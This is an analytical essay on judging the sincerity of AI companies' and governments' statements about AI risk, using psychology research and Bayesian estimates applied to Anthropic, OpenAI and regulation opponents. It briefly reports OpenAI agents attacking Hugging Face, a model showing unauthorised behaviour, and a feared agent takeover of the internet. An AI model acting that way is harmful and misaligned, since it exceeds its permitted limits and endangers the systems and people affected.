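Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Britain complained that the declaration did not adequately address national security, which is consistent with the stated reason for the new name. Many people thought the government was really trying to please the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety and bias.

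Comparing the institute's work before and after the change can help separate these explanations. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, so it had not given up on the fears that led Britain to create it. That suggests the new name was partly presentation. The decision to drop bias as a research topic is more consistent with a political motive, but the institute had never done much work on it, and a small body has good reasons to specialise. Budgets and internal plans from late 2024 would show whether the change began before Trump took office.

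### China's proposals

China published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and China suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. The official reason is that AI should benefit every country and not belong to a few rich countries and companies. Three days before the proposal, the United States had published its own AI plan, which aimed to win the AI race.

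The political explanation for Li's proposal is that China wants poorer countries to adopt its technology and standards, and wants other governments to see American controls on chip exports as selfish. The proposal can serve those purposes and still be sincere. China has an interest in avoiding an AI disaster, and its AI companies already have to register many public services with regulators.

So far, though, China's proposals would mostly commit it to sharing technology and holding talks, which would require little sacrifice. An offer to let foreign inspectors check Chinese data centres, on the same terms as American ones, would be much harder to explain as a bid for influence. China could also give evidence of sincerity by accepting limits that applied to its military, or by continuing to support an organisation headquartered in another country. If America offered mutual inspection and China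 refused, that would count against China's stated reasons, although a government with military secrets might refuse inspectors even if it was sincerely afraid of AI.

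## Common errors in reading other people's motives

Judging whether Amodei, Sacks or Newsom means what he says takes the same skills as judging a colleague or a stranger, and psychologists have tested those skills for decades. People often expect others to be more selfish than they are. They also put too much faith in speakers who seem honest.

### Expecting too much self-interest

Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998), in *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest*, found that people overestimate how far self-interest determines others' attitudes. Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, found a similar mistake in how people judge what motivates others at work. He asked 74 business students to rank eight possible job motivators. Four were external (pay, benefits, job security and praise from a manager), and four were internal, such as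 learning new things or doing something worthwhile. The students then predicted how their classmates, Citibank managers and Citibank customer service staff would rank the same list, with a $10 prize for accuracy.

Only 22 per cent of the students put an external reward first for themselves, but 54 per cent predicted that the managers would, and 85 per cent predicted that the service staff would. On average, the students expected both groups to rank pay first, but both ranked it seventh out of eight. About half the students thought they had won the $10, but only 12 per cent had. If they had assumed that everyone shared their own priorities, 62 per cent would have won. They judged their classmates more accurately, perhaps because they knew them.

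Heath checked the predictions against what the bank's staff said about themselves, and some staff may not have liked to admit that they worked for the money. But people can also exaggerate how selfish they are. Miller (2001) argues in *The norm of self-interest* that Western cultures expect people to be self-interested, so people talk as though they care about self-interest more than they do. Philip Morris's focus groups found business reasons more believable than moral ones, so an executive with a moral reason might give a business one instead.

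Heath thinks outsiders overrate pay because they can see it but can't see how interesting a job is. Observers also tend to underrate pressures that are harder to see. In one classic experiment, people thought a student who had written an essay in favour of Fidel Castro must support him, even when they knew the student had been given the topic. If Heath is right, readers will give too much weight to Anthropic's share price, which is in the newspapers, and too little to a manager's instructions or the opinion of colleagues. A lobbyist's letter, like the Castro essay, is good evidence of what the company wanted to say but poor evidence of what the lobbyist believes.

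Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive Cynicism" in Everyday Theories of Responsibility Assessment*, asked married couples, video game enthusiasts, debaters and darts players to divide responsibility for good and bad joint results, and to guess how others would divide it. People tended to expect more bias from others than the others showed. According to *Naive Cynicism In Psychology*, a summary for general readers, husbands and wives claimed some of the good events in their marriages but also admitted to causing some of the bad ones. Companies sometimes make admissions too. OpenAI has published embarrassing details of its own accidents, and a reader who assumes that companies only flatter themselves will overlook such admissions or look for a hidden benefit.

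Cynicism can also last because nothing corrects it. In the study *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of strangers and said whether they would trust each one in a game played for money. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when they were paid for accuracy. The researchers suspected that this was because people find out when they have trusted a cheat but not when they have refused to trust an honest person. Readers who dismiss a lab's warning as marketing, as Altman did with his remark about "fear-based marketing", seldom go back to see whether it came true. They could keep a dated list of the warnings they dismiss and check it a year later.

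None of these experiments involved anyone with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so it may be reasonable to start out more suspicious of an AI executive than of a bank's telephone staff. *Naïveté and Cynicism in Negotiations and Other Competitive Contexts*, a review of the research, finds that people also often fail to consider others' interests and do worse as a result. Trusting everyone more would therefore be a poor remedy.

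We can test a judgment about someone's motives by asking how we would have read the opposite behaviour. Some critics say that researchers who stay at a frontier lab want the money, and that those who resign and speak out want the fame. Either may be true of a particular person, but a critic who would say both can't use staying or leaving as evidence of selfish motives.

### Trusting a convincing speaker

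Watching an executive answer questions is an unreliable way to tell whether they are lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

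Observers believe 61 per cent of true statements and 53 per cent of lies, so the likelihood ratio for an interview that seems honest is 0.61 / 0.53, or about 1.15. Someone who began with a 20 per cent probability that an executive was sincere should move to about 22 per cent after a convincing interview. Even that overstates the effect, because it assumes that an insincere executive has to lie. An executive who wants audits to burden competitors can truthfully say that AI is dangerous.

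Seeing the speaker doesn't seem to help people judge honesty. They judged about as well from a written transcript as from video with sound, and they did worse with silent video. Speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed also looked less honest. In silent video, observers thought 47 per cent of them truthful, compared with 54 per cent of speakers with less at stake. An executive who looks uncomfortable before a Senate committee may just be afraid that he won't be believed.

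Most chief executives have had a lot of practice at seeming competent, which gives them an advantage when people judge their honesty. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later found that people believe liars who seem credible more often than truthful people who don't.

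Experience of dealing with liars does little to improve people's ability to detect lies. Across 20 direct comparisons that Bond and DePaulo found, experts such as police officers, judges and auditors were no better overall than ordinary people. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) reviewed 108 studies and found no significant relation between confidence and accuracy. A journalist who leaves an interview certain that Altman is sincere, or certain that he isn't, therefore deserves no extra trust for being certain. Having seen someone speak before helps a little, raising accuracy from 52 to 56 per cent in experiments that tested it. Interviews are more useful for getting an executive to make a specific claim or promise that somebody can check later.

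An interviewer's suspicions can affect how honest someone sounds. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment in which students questioned suspects about a staged theft of $100. The researchers told some interviewers that 80 per cent of suspects were guilty and told others 20 per cent. Interviewers who expected guilt were more likely to judge suspects guilty. Interviewers also said they had pressed hardest on the suspects who were innocent. Other people who listened to the tapes thought the suspects whose interviewers expected guilt sounded more defensive. They judged 40 per cent of those suspects guilty, compared with 30 per cent of the rest, though this difference could be chance. So it helps to read the question as carefully as the answer, as with Senator Cruz's loaded question to Altman about prior approval.

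### Believing what suits us

People can be sincere and still be biased. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, argue that negotiations often fail because each side honestly thinks a fair deal is one that favours it. In their best-known experiments, two people read the same 27 pages about a road accident. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other played the driver. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a real judge had awarded. The motorcyclists' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the drivers'. Accurate guesses were rewarded, so both sides presumably believed theirs.

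In another version, some people learned which role they would play before reading the file and others only afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles beforehand settled less often, apparently because they read the evidence with a side already in mind. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated this experiment and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. One of its statistical tests favoured no effect at all, so the original estimate was probably too large.

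Amodei feared AI in 2013, before he knew what role he would have in the industry, so that role is less likely to have biased his fear. He formed his 2026 opinions about audits and release rules after he had the role, so he could hold them sincerely and still be biased, as could Sacks with his own opinions.

Interests can also affect which comparisons seem fair. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes how Loewenstein and Babcock asked the heads of school boards and teachers' unions to list towns comparable to their own. The boards chose towns where teachers earned little, and the unions chose towns where they earned a lot. Little overlap between the two lists strongly predicted a strike. People arguing about AI regulation make similar choices. Amodei prefers to compare it with aircraft regulation, Sacks with the driving licence office, and Kayser-Bril with tobacco. Each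 may think their own comparison is the obvious one. Before relying on any of them, a reader could work through the one the other side would choose.

Stark and Milyavsky note that when lawyers and law students represent a client, they tend to become overconfident and to judge fairness in their own side's favour. Similarly, someone a lab hires to argue for a federal standard may well come to believe in it, even if the lab did not hire them for that belief.

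### Checks for the person doing the judging

Anyone who has followed the argument about Anthropic for a while probably has a side too. Knowing about the bias protects people little. When researchers told participants in the accident experiment about it, the participants expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

Negotiators did much better when they wrote down the weaknesses in their own case. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 23 pairs did this before negotiating and 26 pairs did not. The average gap between the two sides' guesses at the judge's award was $4,676 for the pairs who listed weaknesses and $21,783 for the others. Only 4 per cent of the first group failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the second. The groups were small, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller, but the exercise takes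 little effort. A reader who thinks Anthropic wants to crush startups would have to write down that it supports exempting smaller companies, while one who thinks it is sincere would have to write down that it wants a law with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days but has given itself one of 14 days.

It also helps to write down in advance what evidence would change one's mind. Suppose someone suspects that the White House accord is only for show. She might estimate that the probability of an auditor publishing a critical report within a year is 0.5 if the accord is serious and 0.1 if it isn't. A critical report would then have a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the accord being serious, and the absence of one would have a ratio of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. If she hadn't written down these estimates, she could easily dismiss a critical report as a stunt and treat a year without one as proof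 that she was right.

We can also check our judgment by applying the same test to someone we like. Anthropic's admirers may see its six-week delay as a sacrifice and OpenAI's two-week pause as damage control. If their reason is that only OpenAI was responding to an accident, they should also praise OpenAI for a pause that no accident prompted, and be less impressed if Anthropic delays a model after an accident of its own.

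Finally, people in a company may support the same decision for different reasons. Suppose three managers have to approve a delay in training a model. The head of safety is afraid of an accident, the head of finance wants the computing power for paying customers, and the head of policy wants goodwill in Washington. Each has a single motive, but from outside the company seems to have mixed ones, and a leaked email from the head of policy would be evidence of only one of them. The question of what "the company" really wanted may then have no answer. It is more useful to ask whose approval the delay needed, and whether it would have gone ahead without that person's reason, much as courts do with a government's mixed motives.

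### What the polls ask

Americans are worried about AI, but the main poll results from 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence of whether they believe the companies. In an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 53 per cent said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The differences may partly reflect the wording, because it is easier to be concerned about a threat than to call it likely.

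In another poll, reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The survey questions are all about AI, not the people who warn of it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, cites a Politico poll as evidence that most Americans are "buying" AI leaders' warnings, but someone can fear AI because of films or a threatened job and still think that Altman is talking up his product. The Yahoo survey had already found a majority worried 11 months before the labs' leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, so those warnings can't have caused that result.

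The same survey weakly supports Serazio's view that frightening warnings can help sell AI, or at least need not hurt sales. Eighty-five per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so many people must both fear AI and be satisfied with it.

To learn whether the public believes AI companies, a pollster would have to ask separately about sincerity and accuracy. The pollster could ask whether the heads of AI companies who warn of disaster mostly believe it, mostly say it to help their companies, or both, and then ask whether the respondent thinks they are right. The pollster should ask the same questions about executives who say the danger is small, because otherwise people who distrust every executive would look like people who distrust warnings. The answers would matter to politicians and to the companies' reputations, but they would be weak evidence of what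 any executive believes, because most respondents would have seen the executives only on a screen.

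## A full assessment of the 2026 calls to slow AI development

In September and November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. Both companies could gain from being believed, but they also put their proposals in writing and made some sacrifices, so their calls are a good example for applying all the tests together. We can't use the tests to judge whether slowing down is wise.

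### What the companies proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for his first call, on 12 September. He thought AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by the accident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

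He proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like the access an employee has. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would help where such agreements raised legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

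Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety research, and did not ask anyone to stop training models. He wrote that coordination would give labs this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sceptics can fairly quote that phrase, because a slowdown that binds every lab equally protects the leading lab, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning.

OpenAI made its first proposal on 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It called for international standards led by the United States, common measurements and a common way to report incidents. It also put building an automated AI researcher first among its goals, although that would speed up the process that worried Amodei. OpenAI answered that it would work on alignment together with the automated researcher and find ways to keep people involved.

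Two days later Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). On 28 September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

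Both companies returned to the subject on 30 November, and Amodei's proposals were much more specific than OpenAI's. The table draws on summaries by Parekh and by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | Use of a new frontier model to improve the next one; training or release of models whose safety has not kept up | How capable superintelligence becomes relative to people |
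| First limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen | None named |
| Who checks | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the labs | Not stated |
| If a lab fails | Government can block training or release | Not stated |
| Form | Federal law for companies at or near the frontier | Limits that the labs agree to share |

OpenAI did suggest measuring models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" that it has. The company has published its own scores, so if it ever names a limit, outsiders can compare those scores with it. That would partly answer Downes, who thinks evolving limits are no limits.

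Amodei also said that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Philip Morris, by contrast, privately insisted on keeping its protection from some lawsuits when it asked for regulation.

Leaving states free to regulate is weaker evidence that Anthropic isn't after an advantage, because a large company can cope with fifty sets of rules more easily than a small one can. Continuing to allow lawsuits is harder to explain as a way to gain an advantage, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is a much better target for a lawsuit than a startup with no money to pay damages.

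### How critics explain the calls

The Associated Press report that ABC News published on 27 September linked the warnings to the November elections and the upcoming stock market listings. In June, Marcus had already called such talk "pre-IPO marketing".

Amodei published his longer and stricter proposals almost four weeks after the elections and eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. If the elections and the listing were the main reasons for Anthropic's warnings, the warnings should have faded by then. This is only weak evidence against both explanations, because a listed company still cares about its share price and a new Congress was about to take office. The listing explanation is even weaker for OpenAI, since Altman had already ruled out a listing this year.

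Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits and evaluators have largely fixed costs, which are easier for a big lab to bear. But the waiting period would most hurt the labs whose own models speed up their research the most. The evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company that wanted only to burden its competitors would be unlikely to ask for a rule that slowed it so much. Amodei's request for tighter export controls on China more clearly benefits Anthropic, although he has wanted such controls for years.

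Karpf's best evidence for his view that Amodei puts commerce first is that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals when they get in its way, which is useful because we can check it. He is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had already asked in June for the government to have the power to block a release.

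Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If this financial motive drives the calls, we would expect the labs to use a slowdown to spend less. So far Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its capability teams to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow. That doesn't save money, but the company's published accounts should eventually show whether its spending on training falls.

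Some people who want a much slower pace are just as critical. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the 60- to 90-day wait unless competitors have to do the same. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes had no real choice. Both complaints suggest mixed motives more than cynicism.

### A calculation for Anthropic

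Before combining this evidence, we need to define each explanation. We call Anthropic mainly sincere if it would ask for roughly these rules even if they gave it no advantage. We call it mainly strategic if it would not ask for them without an advantage, even if Amodei thinks AI is dangerous. Its motives are mixed if it wants the rules because of the danger but would abandon any that harmed it too much.

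The table starts from the probabilities in the earlier example of the lab and the bill. Each number below the first row is an illustrative guess at how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true.

| | Sincere | Strategic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Amodei took the danger seriously in 2013 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| He asks for a binding law that leaves companies open to lawsuits | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
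| Anthropic delayed a model with no accident to answer for | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The first call came just before elections and a share sale, and the sale went ahead | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Result | 19% | 15% | 66% |

Multiplying down the columns gives 0.0077, 0.0060 and 0.0269, and dividing each by their sum gives the last row.

At a guess, Amodei's early worry is only twice as likely under the sincere explanation as under the strategic one, because he could have held the fear for years and still have a strategic motive now. His terms get the same ratio because Congress wasn't about to enact them, so he gave up little by asking. The 14-day wait counts against sincerity, but it isn't a new inconsistency. Since February, according to The Star, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should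 do.

Some of the evidence overlaps. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay as his terms, and a company that had decided to look like the cautious lab would probably do both. Once we know about the terms, the delay is less surprising whatever the motive, so we might raise the delay's three numbers to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The share sale and the 14-day wait also overlap, since both come from an unwillingness to fall behind. A sincere company that had gone ahead with its sale would quite likely have chosen a short wait, so we might raise that 0.4 to 0.6.

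With these corrections, the result is 24 per cent sincere, 18 per cent strategic and 58 per cent mixed. It barely changes because one overlapping pair had raised the figure for sincerity and the other had lowered it.

### The sceptic and the sympathiser

Other people would choose different numbers. Each cell in the next table lists the sincere, strategic and mixed values in that order, corrected for overlap.

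| | Middle observer | Sceptic | Sympathiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20 / 40 / 40% | 10 / 60 / 30% | 40 / 20 / 40% |
| Early worry | 0.8 / 0.4 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.2 / 0.8 |
| Terms of the law | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.5 |
| Delay | 0.6 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Timing | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.5 |
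| 14-day wait | 0.6 / 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.4 / 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.7 / 0.7 |
| Result | 24 / 18 / 58% | 3 / 64 / 33% | 62 / 1 / 37% |

The sceptic and the sympathiser have looked at the same five facts and ended further apart than they began. Their disagreement now comes more from how they read the evidence than from their starting probabilities. The sceptic puts the probability that Anthropic is mainly strategic at 64 per cent. That would fall to 7 per cent if she adopted only the sympathiser's readings of the evidence, and to 28 per cent if she adopted only his starting probabilities.

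The sceptic and the sympathiser disagree most about timing. The sceptic thinks a strategic company was three and a half times as likely as a sincere one to speak up just before elections and a share sale. The sympathiser thinks the accident and the faster progress explain the date just as well. Drafts of the September essay, and any messages about when to publish it, would do more to settle this than another speech by Amodei. They disagree next most about Amodei's early worry, and least about the 14-day wait, even though critics have heavily emphasised it.

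Mixed motives score well in all three columns partly because they predict both sacrifices and limits to them. The definition used here implies that Anthropic would withdraw its support if keeping it required a large enough sacrifice. That makes it a little stricter than saying that belief and advantage both play some part, which would fit almost any record, so we would learn nothing by confirming it. Nobody has yet seen Anthropic withdraw its support for these proposals under such pressure, so the 58 per cent is partly a guess about the future.

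### OpenAI's weaker record

OpenAI's record needs a separate calculation. These numbers are already adjusted for overlap, mainly because a company that has resisted government approval would be expected to leave the government out of its proposal.

| | Sincere | Strategic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Altman warned of the danger in early 2015 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
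| He proposed licences, then opposed required approval, then backed compulsory rules after accidents | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The November statement names no first limit, checker or penalty | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI paused training and delayed a model after accidents | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Result | 9% | 31% | 60% |

Altman's early warning is slightly weaker evidence than Amodei's because Altman proposed an AI lab to Musk within months of giving it. The pauses are also weak evidence because they followed such public accidents.

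The changes of position matter most. The sincere explanation gets only 0.2 for them because Altman's views moved more closely with OpenAI's interests than with evidence of danger. But he has said he became more afraid of policy going too far, and an observer who finds this convincing might double the number to 0.4. That would raise the probability that OpenAI is mainly sincere from 9 to 17 per cent.

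The probability that OpenAI's motives are mainly strategic also depends on the starting probabilities. It is 49 per cent with the sceptic's and 17 per cent with the sympathiser's. In the middle observer's calculation, mixed motives remain the most likely explanation for both companies, but the second most likely is strategy for OpenAI and sincerity for Anthropic. These numbers are rough, so the 15-percentage-point gap between the companies' probabilities of sincerity is suggestive at best. The gap could also shrink if a lawsuit made as many of Anthropic's private papers public as Musk's lawsuit did of OpenAI's.

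Brockman's political funding further complicates OpenAI's case. He and Altman both signed the November statement, yet he and his wife are among the main backers of Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. He could consistently want one set of limits for everyone and no state laws. But if he wants strict limits, he has funded a group that opposes most of the laws that would impose any limits.

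### The same test for opponents of regulation

Leading the Future's other main backers are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. We count them as mainly sincere if they would oppose strict AI laws even with no money in AI, and as mainly strategic if they oppose such laws to protect their investments. We can use the same starting probabilities.

The size of these donors' gifts and their long enthusiasm for technology don't help us tell whether they want to protect the country or their portfolios. People with either motive would give just as readily, and the donors' investments in technology are also long-standing. Both facts therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, as would Anthropic's gifts to the other side.

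Two other pieces of evidence help a little. Andreessen Horowitz opposes state safety laws even when they exempt small developers. We might put the probability of this at 0.5 if its founders are sincere, 0.7 if they are strategic and 0.6 if their motives are mixed. Leading the Future accepted New York's RAISE Act after legislators weakened it, and we might put the probability of that at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 respectively.

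The resulting probabilities are 11 per cent for sincere motives, 48 per cent for strategic motives and 41 per cent for mixed motives. Someone who began with the sympathiser's probabilities would get 26, 27 and 47 per cent.

These figures look worse than Anthropic's, but part of the difference comes from what the method can measure. A company that wants rules can show its sincerity by following them early, but a person who thinks rules are harmful has few ways to make a comparable sacrifice, so it would be unfair to hold the lack of one against him. Nor can Andreessen's early views count in his favour, as Amodei's did. If we leave both the delay and the early worry out of Anthropic's calculation, the probability that its motives are mainly strategic rises from 18 per cent to 31. That closes nearly half of the gap with Leading the Future's backers, and the rest depends on a few guesses that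 their friends would dispute.

### What to watch in 2027

Several decisions due over the next year should tell us more than further essays would.

| Decision | Likelier from a sincere actor | Likelier from a strategic one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next training run | Delays it again while OpenAI and Google keep training | Starts in January and publishes little about what the delay achieved |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Lengthens it without waiting for a law | Drops it when a competitor pulls ahead |
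| A federal bill that combines audits with protection from lawsuits | Anthropic's lobbyists try to remove the protection | They accept it or ask for more |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | They publish bad news and keep their access | Anthropic narrows their access |
| OpenAI's first capability limit | A number low enough to hold back a model it is planning | No number, or one it doesn't expect to reach soon |
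| A strict federal law that overrides state laws | Leading the Future's backers accept it as the single standard they asked for | They oppose it too |

Karpf's prediction that Anthropic will revise its proposals once they become inconvenient is a more general form of the third row. The last row tests only the complaint about differing state laws. Andreessen could sincerely think a strict federal law was worse than any patchwork of state laws, but he would then have to stop giving the patchwork as his main objection.

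A second delay by Anthropic could come soonest. Suppose the middle observer thinks the probability of Anthropic delaying again while its competitors keep training is 0.4 if it is sincere, 0.2 if its motives are mixed, and 0.05 if it is strategic. If Anthropic did delay again, her probability that it is mainly sincere would rise from 24 per cent to 43, and her probability that it is mainly strategic would fall from 18 per cent to 4. If it didn't, her probability that it is mainly sincere would fall only to about 18 per cent, because even a sincere company may decide in January that its security work is finished.
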